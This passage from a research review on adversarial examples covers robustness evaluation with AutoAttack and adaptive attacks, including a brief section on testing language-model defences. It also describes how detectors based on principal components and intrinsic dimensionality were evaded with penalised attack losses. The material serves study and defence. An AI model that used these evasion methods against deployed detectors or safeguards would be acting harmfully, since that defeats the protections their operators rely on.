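| LOAT | 45.96% | 51.04% | 51.39% | 51.80% |

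Much of SDM's lead over APGD probably comes from its loss. On the MART network, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also compares the correct class with the highest-scoring incorrect class, had a success rate of 53.70%. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the success rate by only 0.25 to 0.54 points across these networks and four CIFAR-100 networks, so a better attack made little difference in a set that already covered several losses.

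SDM's main advantage is speed. On a large ImageNet network, it succeeded on 70.31% of images in 3.12 hours, while AutoAttack succeeded on 70.52% in 111.92 hours on the same kind of processor. Minimum-norm ensembles have also come close to AutoAttack or beaten it at the usual budgets, so AutoAttack's results on adversarially trained networks don't seem to depend much on which four attacks it uses.

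It is less clear whether a standard set of attacks is enough for other kinds of defence. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, lists the reliability of fixed sets as one of the field's open disputes. It cites an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models by handling losses in which one term's gradient overwhelms the other's. It also cites work on defences that use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean each image before classifying it. The robustness of these defences collapsed once evaluators computed the gradients correctly and took enough random samples.

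### Present practice

AutoAttack is the current standard tool on RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). A shared tool makes it harder to overstate a model's robustness by choosing a weak attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), for example, a CIFAR-10 network trained with a variant of FGSM had 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Shared code also avoids some of the discrepancies between software libraries.

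*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) runs a reduced version of the standard set, leaving out FAB and cutting the number of steps from 100 to 40 to save computation. This gives accuracies about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. The paper argues that its comparisons are still fair because it tests every model the same way. That is reasonable when models differ by several points, but less safe when they differ by less than one, because weakening the attack can change how models rank, as it did with logit pairing.

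A common argument for trusting AutoAttack is that it includes the Square attack, which doesn't use gradients. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses this argument to conclude that masked gradients are unlikely to have inflated its results. The argument is sound for masked gradients, but it doesn't cover a defence like dummy classes, where the Square attack optimises the same wrong objective as the other attacks.

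*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a response to the evaluation checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. The checklist includes varied attacks, convergence checks, and adaptive attacks. AutoAttack provides the variety and some of the checks, but it can't replace an adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks matter a great deal for a defence that changes how the model reaches its answer, but little for another adversarially trained network with an ordinary decision rule, where newer attacks have typically changed the result by less than a point.

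Research on language models has a similar measurement problem. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that evaluators usually test these models' defences against a fixed list of attacks or a computationally weak search, so a good score may only mean the test was easy. The benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) instead generates new attacks for each test by default. It separately replays saved attacks to check whether a result repeats on the same model and carries over to others.

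## Claims about the nature of perturbations that depended on the attack

Researchers who use a narrow set of attacks can be misled about perturbations as well as about defences. Since 2016, researchers have proposed several general descriptions of adversarial perturbations, often after running only a few attacks at default settings. Some used these descriptions to build detectors, which flag perturbed images so that a system can reject them. This gave other researchers a reason to look for perturbations that don't fit the descriptions.

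### Minor principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions, called components, in a set of images and ranks them by how much the images vary along each one, from most to least. For photographs, the first components are mostly broad patterns of light and dark, and the last are mostly fine detail.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, reported that perturbed images put abnormal emphasis on the last principal components. They divided an image's coefficient for each component by that component's usual spread, which is called whitening. Their detector then used only the variance of the last coefficients, which for CIFAR-10 were the 2,500th to the 3,072nd.

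They tested the detector on FGSM with a step of 10 on the 0–255 scale and on an iterative attack with steps of 1. The table gives the probability that a perturbed image scored higher than an unperturbed one, which would be 50% for guessing:

| Dataset | FGSM | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 92.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100% | 92.4% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector by adding a penalty that kept the variance close to its usual value. The attack then failed on every MNIST digit and on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images.

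Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the MNIST analysis with their own ℓ2 attack and saw the same difference, but traced it to the dataset. In clean MNIST images, the pixels at the border are almost always zero, but attacks usually change them slightly. The last 74 of the 784 components are concentrated on those pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. Whitening probably magnified the difference, because it divides each component by its spread, which is close to zero for these components. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, every FGSM image of a digit was more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for clean images.

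On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference and concluded that the method was specific to MNIST. That doesn't explain why the method had worked for Hendrycks and Gimpel on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. A likely reason is that their perturbations were larger. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 10/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 2.2, while Carlini and Wagner's perturbations for an undefended CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.17. A perturbation 13 times as long adds much more to components in which photographs have little detail. The two teams also used different statistics; Carlini and Wagner compared the average size of each coefficient.

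Carlini and Wagner then found exceptions on MNIST by building perturbations that changed only the first components, which the detector missed. They also tested a defence that gives a small network only the first components as input. With 25 components, attacks needed perturbations nearly three times as large as with all 784, but the network was still easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional one. Attacks can therefore succeed without the minor components, although using them can make an attack easier.

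Even after these results, *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) still assumes that adversarial noise lies mainly in the minor components. Its CIFAR-10 detector randomly changes those components of an image to check whether the image is close to a decision boundary. This could detect perturbations that stop near the boundary, whichever components they change, but it would probably miss those that go well past it.

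*Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (2019) instead applies PCA to one ImageNet photograph at a time, treating its 224 rows as the data. The resulting minor components describe only that photograph, so results about them don't settle the claim about a whole dataset.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed that perturbed images lie in regions with unusually many dimensions. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Doubling the radius doubles the neighbours along a line, quadruples them on a flat surface and multiplies them by eight in a solid, so the growth rate indicates the dimension. The estimate for a point $x$ uses the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

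$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left( \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{r_i}{r_k} \right)^{-1}.$$

With three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the estimate is 1.4. With neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4, it is 7.1, because the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance.

Ma and colleagues reasoned that natural images fill only a low-dimensional part of the space of all possible images, and that a perturbation that can change every pixel is likely to move an image out of it. They measured distances between a network's activations, using batches of 100 normal images, and trained a simple classifier on the resulting estimates from every layer.

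On CIFAR-10, a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) scored a perturbed image higher than an ordinary or randomly noisy one with probability 82.4% for FGSM, 99.8% for BIM with 50 steps and 98.9% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. When the detector was trained only on FGSM, this probability was still between 82.3% and 93.3% for four other attacks. Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties, which would support the view that attacks converge. They also added LID to the Carlini–Wagner attack's loss, and this adaptive attack failed at least 95.7% of the time.

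They had run all the attacks at default settings and left the effect of attack confidence to future work. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, took this up by varying $\kappa$, the margin by which the wrong class must lead in the Carlini–Wagner attack. They also tried EAD, the related attack for ℓ1. Athalye and colleagues had already evaded the detector with high-confidence perturbations, so Lu and colleagues tested whether training on such perturbations would repair it. These are their CIFAR-10 results:

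| Attack | $\kappa$ | Ranking score, trained on the same attack and $\kappa$ | Share detected, same training | Share detected, trained on five values of $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 99.1% | 89.2% | 44.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 10 | 93.9% | 65.4% | 43.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 20 | 83.2% | 43.2% | 42.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 40 | 82.9% | 40.4% | 41.7% |
| EAD | 0 | 82.2% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

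The ranking score is the same probability that Ma and colleagues reported. Changing one setting of one attack cut the detection rate by more than half, even though the detector had trained on exactly that setting. Training on a mixture of settings made the detector worse at $\kappa = 0$ and did not help at higher values.

A ranking score of 82.9% is still far above 50%, so the claim still holds as a tendency. Confidence can't be the whole explanation, because 50 steps of BIM also push an image well past the decision boundary, and Ma and colleagues' detector recognised those perturbations best of all. One possible reason is that the Carlini–Wagner attack keeps its perturbations as small as possible at any confidence, while BIM doesn't.

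Lu and colleagues also made perturbations on a different network and transferred them to the target network. For CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 1% of the Carlini–Wagner images with $\kappa = 0$, but this means little because the target classified 96.3% of them correctly. The MNIST results with $\kappa = 40$ are more informative, because about 95% of those Carlini–Wagner images fooled the target, and the detector caught only 36%.

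### High-frequency noise

People often describe perturbations as high-frequency noise because most of them look like static. Frequency here means how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next, so it is high in a fine checkerboard and low in gradual shading.

The frequencies in a perturbation depend partly on how the threat model measures size. Take a linear model with a two-pixel image. The low-frequency change moves both pixels the same way, and the high-frequency change moves them in opposite ways. Suppose the loss has a slope of 3 in the low-frequency direction and 4 in the high-frequency one, so $g = (3, 4)$. If the budget has the form $\delta^{\top} M \delta \le \varepsilon^2$, the most damaging perturbation is proportional to $M^{-1} g$:

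| How the budget weights squared changes | Direction of the best perturbation (low, high) | Share of squared length at high frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Equally, as in ℓ2 | (3, 4) | 64% |
| High frequency counts four times | (3, 1) | 10% |
| Low frequency counts four times | (0.75, 4) | 97% |

The model is the same in all three rows, but someone who saw only one of these perturbations could conclude that the model was vulnerable mainly at high frequencies or mainly at low ones.

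Attackers have also picked the frequencies by hand. A typical frequency-based attack converts the image into frequencies, masks some of them, converts the result back into an image and follows the gradient of the loss through these steps. In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) criticise such attacks for assuming in advance which frequencies matter.

Their own attack uses a budget of the form above. They build $M$ from Gabor functions, short wave patterns that each have a position and a frequency, so the attack can spread its changes across places and frequencies without a preset frequency band. It was more effective than the ordinary and frequency-based attacks they compared it with, including on networks it had not been made for. This is evidence that high frequencies aren't essential to a strong attack. It doesn't show which frequencies ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations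 use, because the new budget allows a different set of perturbations.

"Noise" is also a doubtful description of the high frequencies. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) discusses an experiment by Hendrycks and Gilmer in which models learned to classify images from their high-frequency content alone. Fine detail that looks meaningless to people can therefore identify the class. If different datasets carry this information at different frequencies, the perturbations that fool models trained on them should also differ in frequency.

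### The relabelled-dataset experiment

The best-known claim about perturbations is close to the idea that fine detail can be useful to a model. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that models are vulnerable because they rely on patterns that do predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse.

They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if some correlation remains after the worst allowed perturbation:

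$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 .$$

Suppose cats are labeled $+1$ and dogs $-1$, and an attacker can change any feature by up to 0.1. A feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs is robust, because the attacker can only reduce it to 0.9 for a cat. A feature that equals 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs predicts the class just as well, but the attacker can reverse its sign. Ilyas and colleagues call this second kind of feature useful but non-robust.

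To test whether perturbations contain such features, they perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a target class, then gave it the target class as its new label. A picture of a dog might get a faint perturbation towards "frog" and the label "frog". To people, the new training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on it from scratch and tested that network on ordinary, unperturbed images with their correct labels:

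| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a class fixed by the original one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second network would have learned nothing from them about real frogs.

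The last row is the strongest evidence. With random targets, a perturbation can give even a robust feature a slight correlation with the new label. In the example with cats and dogs, half the images would keep their own class as the target and half would get the other. Shifting the robust feature by 0.1 towards the target gives an average correlation of $(1.1 - 0.9)/2 = 0.1$, so a network could learn a little from it. With fixed targets, where every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the correlation is −0.9, and a network that relied on this feature would get the real test images wrong. A network trained on the fixed targets would likewise do badly if it relied on what people see, so its 43.7% must come from the perturbations.

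In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace offered another interpretation, that the second network might be copying the first (distillation), since the perturbed images carry the first network's decisions. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the networks have different architectures, so the second can't be recovering the first one's weights. They argued that if it is recovering the first one's features, that is their own hypothesis. The reply is convincing, because copied features would help on real images only if they predicted the class there.

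### Perturbations that teach a new model nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, kept the design of this experiment and changed the attack. An ordinary targeted PGD attack reduces the loss of network $f$ for the target class $t$. Nakkiran added the average loss of ten other networks for the correct class $y$:

$$L(f, x+\delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x+\delta, y).$$

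Minimising this sum produces a perturbation that makes $f$ choose the target class while the other ten keep the right answer. A change to a feature that all the networks use would affect the ten as well, so the attack has to find weaknesses peculiar to $f$. Nakkiran ran both attacks on CIFAR-10 with ten steps, and trained new networks on images perturbed and relabelled towards the next class in the list:

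| | PGD, ℓ∞ | Nakkiran, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | Nakkiran, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fools a freshly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy of the new network, correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Accuracy of the new network, shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

The new attack fooled its target almost as often as PGD, with perturbations under the same size limit. But a network trained on the resulting images learned nothing useful about the real classes. It learned to match the visible objects to their wrong labels, as a person would have, and called real dogs frogs. Even with ordinary PGD, the result depended on the norm. With the perturbation budgets used, the newly trained network relied on the visible object more often than the perturbation under ℓ∞, and the reverse under ℓ2.

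Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argued, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.9 on this task. When a network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, perturbations of 0.01 changed its prediction for almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so overfitting caused the weakness.

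In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accepted that perturbations can also come from bugs and said they had never meant to rule this out. They claimed that useful non-robust features exist and cause at least part of the problem, so removing bugs would not be enough to make models robust. They also welcomed Nakkiran's result as further evidence that perturbations transfer when models share features, because his perturbations did not transfer and a new network learned nothing from them.

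This is a fair defence of the experiment, but the broader reading was understandable. The paper's title says that adversarial examples are not bugs, and its introduction attributes vulnerability directly to features that generalise well. Ilyas and colleagues do allow for other causes in a footnote that cites Nakkiran. The broader reading persists in *Ignition Phase* (2025), which attributes vulnerability primarily to non-robust features rather than to encoding errors.

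### How the mixture changes with the budget

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. With fixed targets, networks trained on PGD images reached 33.4% accuracy on real images, and those trained on images from Nakkiran's attack reached 7.8%. With random targets, the accuracies were 62.0% and 11.3%. Guessing would give 10%.

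They then measured how many perturbations of each kind PGD produces. For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same architecture from different random starting points. They compared the four networks' average prediction before and after the perturbation, and divided the difference by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the perturbation barely affects the other networks, so it probably exploits a bug. A score of 1 means that they see as large a change as between real images of the two classes. The table gives the share of successful perturbations that scored below 0.1:

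| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary network | Trained with SAM | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

Someone who ran PGD on the ordinary network at 1/255 would conclude that most perturbations are bugs, but at 8/255, with the same loss and number of steps, they would find almost no bugs. Crawford and colleagues suggest that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than altering a feature, but that gradients favour features once the budget is large enough.

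The score is an imperfect measure of features. It would count a weakness shared by every network of one architecture as a feature of the data, and it could count a slight change to a real feature as a bug. Still, two other results suggest that the distinction between features and bugs is real. Crawford and colleagues took perturbed images and applied the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training. Afterwards, 95.1% of ordinary PGD images kept their wrong label, while 85.7% of the images from Nakkiran's attack went back to the correct one.

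The other result comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. SAM made bugs much rarer at small perturbation budgets, but the average ℓ∞ perturbation that attacks needed to change features was 0.013 with or without it. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

The budget also affects the result of a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They built a training set intended to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses, and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the new network had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary one. At 8/255 it had only 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network had 61.6%. Most of the successful perturbations at 8/255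 changed features and were not bugs, which suggests that the new network had found non-robust features in images that were meant to have none.

### "Some" claims and "all" claims

One attack is enough to show that some perturbations have a property. The relabelled images show that some perturbations contain useful features, and later attacks can't refute this. A claim about all perturbations, like a claim that a model is robust, can be refuted by a single exception, so the evidence for it is only as strong as the search for exceptions.

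An attack can carry out that search. If $P$ is a penalty that is high for images with the property, the attack minimises

$$L(x+\delta, t) + \lambda\, P(x+\delta),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the attack avoids the property. Nakkiran's loss has this form, with the other networks' loss as the penalty.

Carlini and Wagner used the same approach on a claim by Feinman and colleagues that a perturbed image's activations in the last hidden layer are unlike those of training images from its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, they found exceptions without adding a penalty, since 80% of their perturbed images were more typical by this measure than the originals. On MNIST, ordinary Carlini–Wagner perturbations fit the claim. Adding a penalty produced perturbations that didn't, so the claim was wrong for MNIST perturbations in general, but their average ℓ2 size rose from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough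 for people to begin to notice.

Failing to find a perturbation that evades a detector is weak evidence that none exists, as Hendrycks and Gimpel's attempt to evade their own detector showed. Carlini and Wagner at first had a similar failure against a detector that switches off random parts of a network and flags images whose predictions vary. It caught 60% of the images from their first tailored attack. They traced this to a loss that gradient descent handled badly. An attack with a different loss succeeded 98% of the time, though on CIFAR-10 the perturbations had to be about five times as large as without the detector.

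Claims about most perturbations also need to specify which set of perturbations they describe. There is no natural way to draw a typical perturbation from all the harmful ones, so "most" can only mean most of those a given attack finds on a given model and dataset, within a given budget. Like Stevinson and colleagues, Menn and colleagues avoid the stronger claim about all perturbations by allowing for causes other than the one they studied.
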